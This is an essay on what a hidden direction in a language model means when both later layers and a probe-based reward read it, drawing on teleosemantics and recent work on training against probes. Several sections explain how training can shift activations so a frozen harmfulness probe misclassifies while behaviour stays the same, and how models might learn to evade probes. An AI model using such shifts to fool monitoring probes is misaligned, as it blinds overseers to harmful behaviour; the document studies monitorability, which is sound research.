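# What a hidden direction means when both later layers and a reward function read it

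## Background: states, their producers and their users

Consumer-based semantics is the view in the philosophy of mind that an internal state of a brain or a machine means whatever has to be true for the parts that use it to succeed in the normal way. Philosophers call a part that uses the state its consumer, the part that makes the state its producer, and the state's meaning its content.

The view is simplest when a state has one consumer. Some recent methods of training language models may give it two. A device outside the network reads numbers from inside it and turns them into a score, and training changes the network to raise later scores. The network's later layers also use such numbers to produce text. The two consumers may require different things from the same numbers, in which case it is unclear which of them, if either, determines the content.

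### Activations, directions and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network refines the result. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final token to assign a probability to every possible next token.

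An activation is the temporary list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of text. The weights are the network's lasting settings, which change only in training.

An activation of *d* numbers, where *d* often runs to several thousand, picks out a point in a space of *d* dimensions. A direction is a fixed line in that space. If *h* is the activation and *w* is a list of *d* numbers that marks the direction, scaled to length 1, then

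$$w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

gives the activation's position along the direction, which is a single number.

Researchers find directions with probes. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the network, that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the text. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts, records the network's activations on them, and looks for the *w* that best separates the two groups. A linear probe uses only the position along that one direction, plus a cut-off. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), 100 labelled examples of each kind were enough to fit a probe in each of 12 models. In the same experiments, reading only the last token of a formatted prompt gave one direction, while pooling the highest values across all tokens gave another,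 nearly at right angles to the first in the same layer. Removing one left the other almost intact. So separating the groups well does not show that a probe has found the feature the network uses in its computation.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four claims that people conflate when they say that a state represents something: that the state carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that it is in a format other parts could use, and that other parts do use it. For example, a rat searching a maze for food could have brain activity that carries easily readable information about the texture of the walls, yet make no use of that information. A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a simple format, but it takes an intervention to show that later stages depend on it.

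The standard example is a small language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes on its activations identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of only 1.7%. But a powerful enough probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations to correspond to a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit. Steering is a common and simple version of this test, in which researchers add a vector along some direction to an activation and check whether the output changes.

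### From a probe's score to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a response, a grader gives it a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Good graders are expensive for tasks such as checking whether a paragraph of history is accurate, and a probe can be a cheaper substitute.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce hallucinations (confident false statements) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They first had a stronger model with web search mark factual claims as supported or hallucinated, and fitted probes to predict those marks from activations. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes, fitted to the stronger model's verdicts on such repairs, then scored the attempt, and that score went into the reward.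 Each rewarded attempt cost about a ninetieth as much as it would have with the original grading. The whole system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Most of that gain came from repairs made while the system was running, and 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model's own greater accuracy.

Their probes combine information from several tokens, so they are more complex than a single direction. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler judge, a linear probe on the last token's activation in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When trained on 100 questions, the probe scored 0.805 on macro-F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Training on 1,000 questions raised the score only to 0.834. A probe of the same linear design then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

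A reward readout is a probe whose score is used to train a network. During training, Prasad and colleagues ran theirs on a frozen (unchanged) copy of the starting model. The question of what a hidden direction means is hardest when the readout scores the network being trained, because the readout and the network's later layers then read the same activation.

### How use can fix content

If a state meant whatever it goes along with, it could never be wrong, because every apparent error would widen its meaning to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who takes a small fox for a cat. If her state means whatever causes it, then it must mean "a cat or a small fox", since a fox has now caused it, and Joan has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation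 in ML*, point out that it applies equally to claims about neural networks that rest on correlation between activations and the world.

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) looks at what a state is for and explains the idea with vervet monkeys. Vervets have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. For *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980) played recordings of the calls when no predator was around. Leopard alarms made monkeys run into trees, eagle alarms made them look up, and snake alarms made them look down. Monkeys on the ground looked down in 14 of 19 trials with snake alarms and in 1 of 19 with leopard alarms.

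The calling monkey is the producer and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. According to Papineau, the consumers' behaviour determines what the call means. They respond by looking up, which helps them survive if an eagle is near, so the call means "eagle". It would still mean "eagle" if callers regularly gave it for fast-moving clouds and low-flying aircraft.

Papineau's general scheme has four terms. A consumer, whose function is to achieve some end *E*, responds to a state *R* with some behaviour *B*. If *B* will bring about *E* under condition *C*, then *R* represents *C*, and the producer's function is to make *R* when *C* holds. For the eagle alarm, *R* is the call, *B* is looking up, *E* is survival, and *C* is the presence of an eagle.

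This allows for error, even constant error. Papineau supposes, for the sake of argument, that clouds and aircraft set off the great majority of eagle calls. Natural selection could well favour monkeys that call this readily, because a missed eagle can be fatal and a needless glance does little harm. But the monkeys benefit from the calls only when there really is an eagle, and those occasions determine the call's content. A call at a cloud is therefore false, however common such calls are.

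A part's function is the job that selection, training or a designer put it there to do, as opposed to everything it happens to do. Millikan (1995), whose earlier work supplied the terms producer and consumer, explains the idea in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. Roughly, the proper function of a type of thing is what things of that type have done that explains why they keep being reproduced. For example, the function of the blink reflex is to keep things out of the eye, even though it may fire uselessly many times for each time it does so.

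The words "in the normal way" also matter, because a belief can lead to success by luck. One of Papineau's monkeys, thirsty, sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool halfway there. It gets water by luck, since the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Millikan's rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, bases content on the past occasions when a consumer's response produced the benefit that explains why consumers of that kind still exist. The content is the state of affairs that had to match the representation on those occasions. "Normal" here refers to this history and has very little to do with how often something happens.

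In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski challenged the emphasis on consumers with an example about imaginary creatures, the kimu. A mutation makes some kimu approach red things. At dawn they climb hills to see the red sunrise, and so escape the predators that hunt in the valley. Approaching red has no other benefit for them. A strict consumer-based account implies that their inner state means "free of predators", although redness triggers it, and Pietroski found that hard to believe. Papineau accepts the result for a creature that has only this one use for the state. He replies that if the same state guided many kinds of behaviour with many ends, its content would be whatever condition secured them all, which might well be redness. On his view, a state's meaning depends partly on how many uses it has. Millikan rejects the reading of her theory in which the consumer alone fixes content, and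 her later work gives the producer more weight.

Later fieldwork complicates the monkey example. Fischer (2020), in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, reports that a statistical classifier sorted female vervets' alarm calls by predator with 98.7% accuracy, but with only 71.4% accuracy once the sample included similar calls from fights. Green monkeys, a related species, gave calls much like the vervets' eagle alarm when researchers flew a drone over them. Fischer concludes that calling is largely hard-wired while listeners learn to interpret the calls, and likens the calls to smoke as a sign of fire rather than to words. The overlap with fighting calls makes it less plausible that each call has exactly one content, but it does not refute Papineau's account of what content would be. The green monkeys that called at the drone are a fair example of producers responding to the wrong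 thing.

### Describing and directing

The states discussed so far describe how things are, but states can also direct. Millikan illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A list of groceries may be an inventory of what is in the bag or a shopping list of what to buy. If the list and the bag disagree, the mistake is in the list when it is an inventory and in the bag when it is a shopping list. Millikan holds that simple signals often describe and direct at once. A hen's food call describes, because it works properly only if there is food there, and it directs, because its function is to bring the chicks over to eat. The call therefore has two contents, "here's food" and "come and eat", even though the chicks are its only consumers. Similarly, a position far along a direction in a language model might describe the last claim as doubtful, direct the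 network to take the claim back, or do both.

### The parts of a network

Papineau and Millikan's scheme applies fairly easily to language models, though neither was writing about them. Papineau allows the producer and the consumer to be parts of one animal, as when a monkey's visual system produces a state that its motor system uses. A consumer's job may also be to make further representations. For example, some parts of the visual system detect edges, and other parts use their output to represent whole objects. The edge detectors' states represent edges because the object-representing parts treat them in ways that suit edges.

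A layered network resembles that second arrangement. The layers up to the one that a probe reads are the producer, and the state is the activation's position along the direction. The later layers are the consumer, and they respond by changing the probabilities of the next tokens. Position along a direction is a matter of degree. Millikan's theory can accommodate this because she assigns content to whole families of related states. In the honey bee's dance, the length and angle of the run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar. Positions along a direction might similarly vary with how likely something is, or how much of it there is.

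A reward readout that scores the same activation is a candidate for a second consumer. It takes in the position and responds with a score, and its job is to make that score agree with the labels to which researchers fitted it. (Whether a device outside the network can be a consumer in the full sense is open to dispute.)

The same direction might represent one thing for the later layers and another for a reward function. Suppose that activations lie far along some direction when a text is about an obscure person. The later layers respond by making words such as "reportedly" more likely, which improves the network's predictions because people hedge more when they write about obscure subjects. Researchers then notice that the direction also predicts false claims fairly well, because the network makes most of its mistakes about obscure people. They turn it into a reward readout meant to penalise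 false claims. Now the network writes a true sentence about a little-known painter, and the activation lies far along the direction. The state is correct for the later layers, since the painter is obscure, but the readout wrongly treats the sentence as false.

### Functions without natural selection

All of this assumes that parts of a network have functions, although networks did not evolve. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role of evolution. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, the loss, and keeps the settings that reduce it. On this view, the function of a particular arrangement of weights is its contribution to lowering the loss. They consider the objection that mutations in nature are random, whereas training moves the weights in directions chosen to lower the loss. They reply that this difference does not matter for content, because both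 are optimisation processes that supply a goal, and with it a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

Someone who takes Millikan's definition literally could still object to this brief reply, because she ties function to reproduction, and a training run need not contain a population of rival networks that copy themselves. But philosophers in this tradition have long allowed other sources of function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Papineau has appealed to learning, Fred Dretske to conditioning, and Justin Garson to processes that keep some items and drop others without copying any. Training looks a good deal like learning in this sense. The network has its present settings because earlier adjustments of the same kind reduced the loss, and a function needs that sort of explanation.

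Landau and Keren reach a similar view from a different puzzle, that of Swampman, an exact physical copy of a human being created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary past, so on the classical theory its states have no content, however intelligently it behaves. Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but holds that they could acquire it as Swampman dealt with its surroundings and learned from feedback. If so, functions can come from learning, from design, or from the way successful patterns of behaviour become stable. Landau and Keren add that to say what a state represents, one first has to find out what the downstream parts of a network do with it.

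If training gives directions their functions, it can do so more than once. A language model is first trained at length to predict text, which shapes both its early and later layers. Later training on a readout's score has a different target. A direction can therefore have a history of being useful for prediction and a more recent history of earning reward.

### Which reader?

Published theories of content suggest four answers to whether the direction in the imaginary case means "obscure subject" or "false claim", though each answer extends a theory beyond the cases philosophers designed it for. The later layers may determine the meaning, because they turn the activation into the network's behaviour. The reward readout may determine it, because its scores help to explain why the trained network produces the activations it does. The direction may have a separate meaning for each reader, so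 that the same position along it can be correct for the later layers and wrong for the readout. Or the meaning may be unsettled wherever the two readers' requirements conflict, since Millikan's theory requires producers and consumers that cooperate.

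## How a reward reaches the direction it reads

A reward readout can help determine what a direction means only if its scores affect the direction. A training algorithm can use those scores to change which replies the network writes, or to change the activation the network computes on a given reply. Many training methods do only one of these.

### Two terms in one gradient

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the network, with its current weights, writes the reply $y$ to some prompt. Let $R(y)$ be the reward for that reply, which here is the score that a readout gives to the network's own activation on $y$. The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, the average over all possible replies weighted by their probabilities:

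$$J = E[R(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

To raise $J$, the algorithm needs the gradient $\nabla J$, which lists how fast $J$ changes as each weight changes. A small step along the gradient raises $J$ more than any other step of the same size.

The weights enter the sum twice. They determine how likely each reply is, and they also determine the activation that the readout scores. Both factors therefore change when the weights do, and the product rule gives

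$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi(y) + \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla R(y)$$

The second sum is already an average over the network's replies, so an algorithm can estimate it by sampling some. The first sum becomes one too, because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi / \pi$, which allows $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ to replace $\nabla\pi$:

$$\nabla J = E[R\,\nabla \log \pi(y)] + E[\nabla R(y)]$$

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this formula for computations that mix random sampling with differentiable steps. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) gives the same formula for any quantity that depends on the weights both directly and through what the system samples. For a readout that scores activations, we can call $E[R\,\nabla\log\pi]$ the output term and $E[\nabla R]$ the activation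 term.

The output term changes which replies are likely. For a sampled reply, $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ is the weight change that makes that reply more likely, and the reward sets the size and sign of the step. The activation term holds the replies fixed and changes their scores. In the simplest case, the reward is $-z$, where $z = w \cdot h$ is the activation's position along the direction. The activation term is then $E[-\nabla z]$, the weight change that moves activations back along $w$ fastest while the text stays the same.

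The two terms also act on different parts of the network. Once the text is fixed, an activation at layer 20 does not depend on the weights of layer 21 or later layers. The activation term therefore adjusts only the producer, meaning the layers up to and including the one the readout scores. The output term depends on the network's final probabilities, so it adjusts the later layers as well.

### Why reinforcement learning usually omits the activation term

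Most reinforcement learning for language models has no activation term to omit. For example, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem and returns 1 or 0. This reward depends only on the text, so changing the weights does not change the reward for a given text, and $\nabla R$ is zero. Schulman and colleagues explain this with a dependency diagram. The derivative of the reward adds a term to the formula only if some path runs from the weights to the reward without passing through a random sample.

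The output term is also easier to compute because it needs the reward's value but not its derivative. The standard algorithms rely on it because it works even when the reward jumps from 0 to 1 or comes from a program that can't be differentiated. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the reward is a number that multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$ for every token of the reply.

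Programmers seldom code the gradient itself. They write a stand-in, $\log \pi(y) \times R(y)$, and let software differentiate it. The result is the output term only if the software treats $R$ as a constant. Weber and colleagues describe the operation programmers use for this, "stop gradient", which keeps a quantity's value and sets its derivative to zero. If the reward comes from a readout on the network's own activations, the activation term is no longer zero. The same code still runs, but because it treats the reward as a constant, it leaves that term out, and training follows only part of the gradient of $J$.

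Omitting the reward's derivative sometimes leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Suppose the reward is $\log q(y) - \log \pi(y)$, which penalises the network for drifting away from a reference model $q$. Its derivative with respect to the weights is $-\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which averages to zero over the network's own replies because their probabilities always sum to 1. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) relies on this fact when it treats such a reward as detached from the weights. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) describe the opposite mistake in open-source training code, where programmers differentiate an estimate of the drift penalty directly and so lose the output term. With the simplest estimate, the remaining term averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the drift.

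No such identity applies to a readout's score. The average of $\nabla R$ is generally not zero, so leaving it out changes where training goes. Designers can keep it, though. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a piece of reasoning by the probability that the network itself then gives to the known correct answer. That reward depends directly on the weights, and the method keeps both terms of the gradient. The first term makes useful reasoning more likely, and the $\nabla R$ term makes the correct answer more likely given that reasoning. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the paper's smallest model scored 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for the same model trained with a separate checker.

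Zhou and colleagues want the network to give the right answer a higher probability, so the extra term helps them. With a readout, however, the designer wants better behaviour, and a better score is only a sign of it. The activation term changes the activation in the way that improves the score fastest, whether or not the behaviour improves. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, writes that differentiating through a probe gives the network "strong gradient signals on how to break it".

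### How activations move anyway

Leaving out the activation term does not hold the activations still. Many of the weights that make a reply likely also compute the activation, so a step that changes one usually changes the other. Suppose the algorithm takes a small step of size $\eta$ after a reply $y$. The activation's position on some other text $y'$ then changes by roughly

$$\Delta z(y') \approx \eta\,R(y)\;\nabla \log \pi(y) \cdot \nabla z(y')$$

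The change is zero only when the two gradients are at right angles. It comes entirely from weights up to the layer that the readout scores, because $z$ does not depend on later weights. Its sign has no fixed relation to what the readout rewards. For example, a step that makes a harmless reply more likely could move the activations on harmful text towards the readout's cut-off or away from it.

An experiment in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) shows some sign of this. Wehner and Fritz trained a small model, without using a probe, to prefer replies that an ordinary text classifier scored as less toxic. New probes fitted afterwards separated toxic from non-toxic replies with an AUROC of only 0.770, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. This was a single run, and the model was also writing fewer toxic replies by then, so moving activations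 may not be the only cause of the low figure.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, contrasts language models with human brains. In his deliberately simplified picture, the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them by different rules. A reward can depend on a belief, such as the belief that a friend is suffering, while directly adjusting only the desires. Byrnes writes that "The loop doesn't close" because no part of the update directly spoils the belief the reward depends on. A language model lacks this division. Using the readout's score as a plain number gives it some of the same protection, since no gradient passes back through the readout, but the update still changes weights that produce the state being read.

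Byrnes later added a footnote about a risk that remains even in the brain-like version. If a deceptive plan that does not trigger the alarm occurs by chance, the reward will make it more common. In a language model, this selection works on text. The weights and the text together determine the activation, so the output term can favour one reply over another but not one activation over another for the same reply. If two replies are equally harmful and one happens to score as less harmful, training will make that one more frequent. Earlier words also affect the network's activations on later ones, so changing the wording near the start of a reply can alter the score near the end. One commenter under Nanda's post guessed that models would learn fairly quickly to reason in ways that do not trigger the probe. Nanda says he does not know how much harder a probe is to break when no gradient passes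 through it.

### Four arrangements

Existing methods for using a readout in training differ in which model's activation the readout scores and which term of the gradient they use.

| Arrangement | Activation that the readout scores | Term in use | Readout during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss passed back through a frozen readout | The trained network's own | Activation term | Fixed |
| Loss passed back through a refitted readout | The trained network's own | Activation term | Refitted between steps |
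| Score used only as a number | The trained network's own | Output term; the activation term exists but training omits it | Fixed or refitted |
| Score taken on a frozen copy | The copy's | Output term; the activation term is zero | Usually fixed |

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the activation term alone. At each step, the network writes replies, a probe scores the activation on each token, and training backpropagates a penalty through the probe to the network's weights. The penalty on a token is $\max(0, 1+z)$, where $z$ is the probe's output and is positive for text that the probe classes as harmful. The penalty is zero when $z$ is −1 or lower. Training treats the replies as fixed text, so no part of this penalty's gradient comes from making some replies likelier than others. The network's replies can still change, because later layers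 use the changed activation. Another loss term limits unrelated changes by comparing the network's output probabilities on harmless exchanges with those of the starting network. Wehner and Fritz passed a gradient through a frozen probe in a simpler setting, where they trained a model to predict online comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the usual prediction loss.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes* also covers probes that are refitted during training. After each update to the network, the probe trains for a few steps on the network's current activations for a fixed set of labelled examples. In one version the probe continues from its previous parameters, and in another it starts from scratch. The probe stays fixed while the network updates, so the gradient doesn't account for how the next refit will change the probe.

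Nanda worries more about regularly refitting the probe during training than about keeping it frozen. If the probe is frozen, he expects that researchers could probably fit a new one after training. Repeated refitting discourages the network from being readable by any probe, and might produce networks that no simple probe can read. He presents this as a guess that needs testing. A commenter objected that he had given no clear argument for it, because a network that has changed its representations once in a way that a new linear probe can still read may well keep doing so.

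A reward can also use a probe's score purely as a number. Nanda describes including the score in the reward for reinforcement learning, without passing a gradient through the probe to the network. The probe still reads activations from the network being trained. If those activations drift, the same text can earn a different reward late in training than it did at the start, even though its harmfulness hasn't changed.

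Researchers can also use a probe's scores to label training data. For each prompt, Wehner and Fritz had the starting model write five replies, and a probe scored the model's average activation on each one. They marked the reply with the lowest toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones. They computed every label before training began, so the probe never scored the changing network, which is also the main feature of using a frozen copy.

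Prasad and colleagues, who rewarded a model for repairing its own false claims, explicitly used a frozen copy. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) did too, in training a model, the generator, to write exercises of suitable difficulty for another model, the solver. In its mathematics and coding tasks, an exercise is suitable if the solver gets it right in one, two or three of eight attempts. Running those attempts for every new exercise is slow, so the researchers fitted a probe to predict the result. During training, the generator writes an exercise, a frozen copy of the original generator processes the text, and the probe scores the copy's activation.

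The reward then depends only on the text and on weights that never change, so the activation term is exactly zero and the output term is the whole gradient. Wolf and colleagues point out that the generator cannot raise its reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads. It can still raise the reward by writing text that the copy responds to favourably, and their generator drifted towards a narrow range of topics when it trained against a single fixed probe.

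If the readout uses a frozen copy of the network, it never reads the trained network's own direction during training. The two networks start out identical, so the direction has the same role in both. As training proceeds, the direction's role in the trained network can change without affecting the reward that a given text receives. Prasad and colleagues note that the activations could even come from a different model. Ordinary reward models are close to this arrangement. A commenter under Nanda's post observed that a reward model with a linear output is in effect a probe on the last activation of a language model, which is normally separate from the one being trained.

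It is therefore doubtful that such a readout is a consumer of the trained network's states during training, since it reads the copy's states instead. This can change after training. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on the trained network to choose the best of several repairs, and found that the probes worked about as well there as on the original.

### A shifted state

An invented example shows what the activation term can do when a readout scores the network during training. Suppose harmful text lies at $z = +1$ along the direction and harmless text at $z = -1$, in equal amounts. The readout's cut-off is at 0, and the penalty is $\max(0, 1+z)$, as above. Harmful text gets a penalty of 2 and harmless text gets 0, so the average penalty is 1.

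Now subtract 2 from both positions, and let the later layers add 2 back before they use the state.

| | Harmful text | Harmless text | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position before the shift | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Position after the shift | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Value the later layers use after the correction | +1 | −1 | not scored |

The penalty is gone, but every output probability is unchanged, so the network responds to harmful requests as before. The frozen readout now classes all text as harmless, only because its cut-off is in the wrong place. Harmful and harmless text are still 2 apart, and a refitted readout with its cut-off at −2 would separate them perfectly. The frozen readout still gives harmful text the higher score, so its AUROC remains 1.0.

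Ordinary gradient steps can lead to this result. The penalty has a slope of 1 for harmful text. Harmless text sits at the edge of the region without a penalty, so moving it further down doesn't change its penalty. Suppose that the easiest weight to change is a constant that the layer adds to every activation. Lowering that constant by $s$ moves both harmful and harmless text, and reduces the average penalty to $(2-s)/2$, which reaches 0 when $s = 2$.

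The penalty sends no gradient to the later layers, so something else must cause their correction. It could be the part of the loss that keeps the network's outputs close to the original ones. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, that part covers only harmless exchanges. That would be enough in this example, because the shift is the same for both kinds of text and a correction that restores one also restores the other. Once the later layers make the correction, this part of the loss is also zero, so it doesn't discourage the shift and may help complete it.

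The penalty would also fall to 0 if only harmful text moved, from +1 to −1. Both kinds of text would then have the same position along the direction, so the later layers could no longer use it to treat them differently. If those layers had been using the direction to produce harmful replies, the replies would change. The penalty is the same in both cases, although the network's behaviour changes only in this one.

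Before training, a position of −1 corresponded to harmless text for both the later layers and the frozen readout. After the shift, the later layers handle text at −1 as harmful, as they used to do at +1, while the frozen readout still scores it as harmless.

The shift brings no lasting gain if researchers refit the readout. The new cut-off is at −2, harmful text is again 1 above it and harmless text 1 below, and the average penalty is back to 1. The network could shift again, but the next refit would catch up. The penalty can stay low in two ways. The readout may become unable to separate the activations on harmful and harmless text, which is what Nanda fears. Or the network may stop producing harmful-type activations when it writes, while the readout still separates the labelled examples. The second is possible because researchers refit the readout on a fixed stock of labelled replies, whereas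 the penalty applies to whatever the network writes.

### The same scores used as numbers

Suppose instead that training uses the scores only as numbers. The network has two possible replies to a prompt, a harmful one at $z = +1$ and a harmless one at $z = -1$, each with probability 0.5. The reward is $-z$, so the harmful reply gets −1 and the harmless reply gets +1.

*When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) uses a convenient simplification for such cases, in which each reply has its own adjustable number, called a logit. If $a_1$ is the logit of the harmful reply and $a_2$ that of the harmless one, the harmful reply's probability is

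$$\pi_1 = \frac{e^{a_1}}{e^{a_1} + e^{a_2}}$$

Raising $a_1$ raises $\log \pi_1$ at a rate of $1 - \pi_1 = 0.5$ and lowers $\log \pi_2$ at a rate of $\pi_1 = 0.5$. The output term for $a_1$ is the average over the two replies of reward times rate:

$$0.5 \times (-1) \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times (+1) \times (-0.5) = -0.5$$

With $a_2$ fixed, one step of unit size therefore lowers $a_1$ by 0.5, which cuts the harmful reply's probability from 0.5 to $1/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about 0.38, and raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.24. If $a_2$ also takes its step of +0.5, the probability falls to about 0.27 and the expected reward rises to 0.46. The positions along the direction are still +1 and −1, so all of the gain comes from writing the harmful reply less often.

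Now repeat the calculation with the shifted state. The positions are −1 and −3, so the rewards are +1 and +3, and the output term is

$$0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 \;+\; 0.5 \times 3 \times (-0.5) = -0.5$$

Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the output term on average, so Schulman and colleagues subtract the average reward first to reduce noise. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, samples several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its spread. If there are two replies with different rewards, those rewards become −1 and +1 whatever their original values. Only differences between rewards affect the result, so a readout can be accurate and still useless for training. Wolf and colleagues found that a probe could classify held-out examples well but give nearly the same reward to everything the generator wrote, so they measured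 how much the rewards varied before choosing a probe.

The shift raised the expected reward by 2, but an algorithm that uses only the output term puts no direct pressure on the weights to make it. A change of weights that leaves every output probability the same does not alter $\log \pi$ for any reply, so it contributes nothing to $E[R\,\nabla\log\pi]$. The shift together with its correction is such a change, so all of the direct pressure towards it comes from the activation term.

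In this simplification, the two logits are free numbers, so adjusting them doesn't change the activations. In a real network, the only way to change a reply's probability is to change weights that also affect other replies and many activations. The positions would then drift from +1 and −1 by amounts that the reward does not directly control.

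## The case that later layers fix the meaning

On the simplest view, a direction's meaning depends on how the later layers use it. Only those layers turn the activation into text, and they still do so after training, when researchers can disconnect a reward readout without changing the output. In the hypothetical case of the little-known painter, the direction then means "obscure subject", and the readout that penalises the sentence has misread a correct state.

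Papineau's scheme supports this answer, because it assigns meaning to a state according to what a consumer does in response. The later layers respond to the activation by changing the next words, whereas a reward readout produces a score that affects the network only through changes to its weights. By then the network has already written the text, so the score can change how it handles later texts but not how it used this activation.

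### What an outside decoder can show

Neuroscientists faced a similar question before anyone trained language models on probe scores. In a common experiment, people view two kinds of image in a brain scanner, and a linear classifier learns to tell from their brain activity which kind they saw. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that the classifier's success is not strong evidence of what the activity represents. Researchers often conclude that it is, an inference the paper calls the decoder's dictum.

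The dictum relies on a resemblance between the classifier and the brain. Many models of the brain assume that neurons combine the signals they receive in something like a weighted sum. A linear classifier also computes a weighted sum, so if it can extract some information, the brain presumably can too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy. Given enough signals, a classifier will probably find a weighted sum that tells the two conditions apart, but the brain may not compute that sum.

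Vision provides a test because neuroscientists know a good deal about which brain areas process what. Most cells in area MT respond to a particular direction of movement, whereas fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. Yet in one experiment that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and only 65% from MT. A classifier also failed to recover the identity of faces from scans of certain areas in macaque brains, even though recordings from single cells show that those areas strongly represent it.

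Part of this mismatch comes from the scanner, because each point in a scan averages over a block of tissue more than two millimetres wide. A probe on a language model avoids this problem because it reads exactly the numbers that the next layer receives. The probe can still be greedy, though, because it can combine thousands of numbers from each activation. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes another problem. In a simulation, a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features, because a fixed rule links the two systems. A probe could likewise recover a property that the network never computes, if that property follows from others that the network does compute.

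Linking decoded information to behaviour helps somewhat in showing that the brain uses it. Ritchie and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged shapes while in a scanner. A classifier could recover the shape's category from early visual areas and from a later area, the lateral occipital cortex. In the later area it succeeded only on trials that people got right, while in the early areas it did equally well whether they were right or wrong. This suggests that only the later area's information guides the answers. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but don't think that predicting behaviour is enough, because a region can carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses. They see more promise in studies where the arrangement of activity patterns that the classifier reads also predicts reaction times. People in these studies respond faster when the pattern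 lies further from the classifier's boundary.

A reward readout's accuracy in predicting false claims doesn't show that any part of the network responds to the direction as a sign of falsehood. A classifier that predicts behaviour has the same weakness.

De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues make the complaint using information theory in their 2016 paper *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* Information needs a receiver, and they argue that brain-imaging studies have tended to treat the experimenter as the receiver, when the important question is what the rest of the brain can pick up. A Psychonomic Society post about the paper, *Opening the black box within the black box*, quotes their hope that researchers will think less about what they can decode and more about what the brain could. A reward readout is a clear case of the experimenter as receiver. Unlike a neuroscientist's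 reading, the score is used in training, but the network still has no access to it while generating text.

### Criteria for language models

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns requirements from the philosophy of cognitive science into tests for language models. She divides a network at the layer of interest into an upstream system that produces the activation and a downstream system that turns it into output. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

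Harding's example of misrepresentation is a network that judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher might explain that the network mistook "waltzes" for a verb, but this explains the error only if the later layers processed the word as they normally process verbs. Harding therefore calls a representation incorrect when it leads the downstream system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. By that standard, the network does not misrepresent a sentence that misleads only the readout.

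Harding presents her criteria as building blocks for a theory and leaves open which parts of a system matter. She intends her tests to suit accounts that stress the producer as well as those that stress the consumer. Her example also shows that a consumer need not belong to the original network. To judge grammar, the language model BERT needs an extra linear classifier, which researchers attach after the last layer and train together with BERT. This classifier has the same form as a probe, but Harding treats it as part of the system, presumably because its output is the system's answer.

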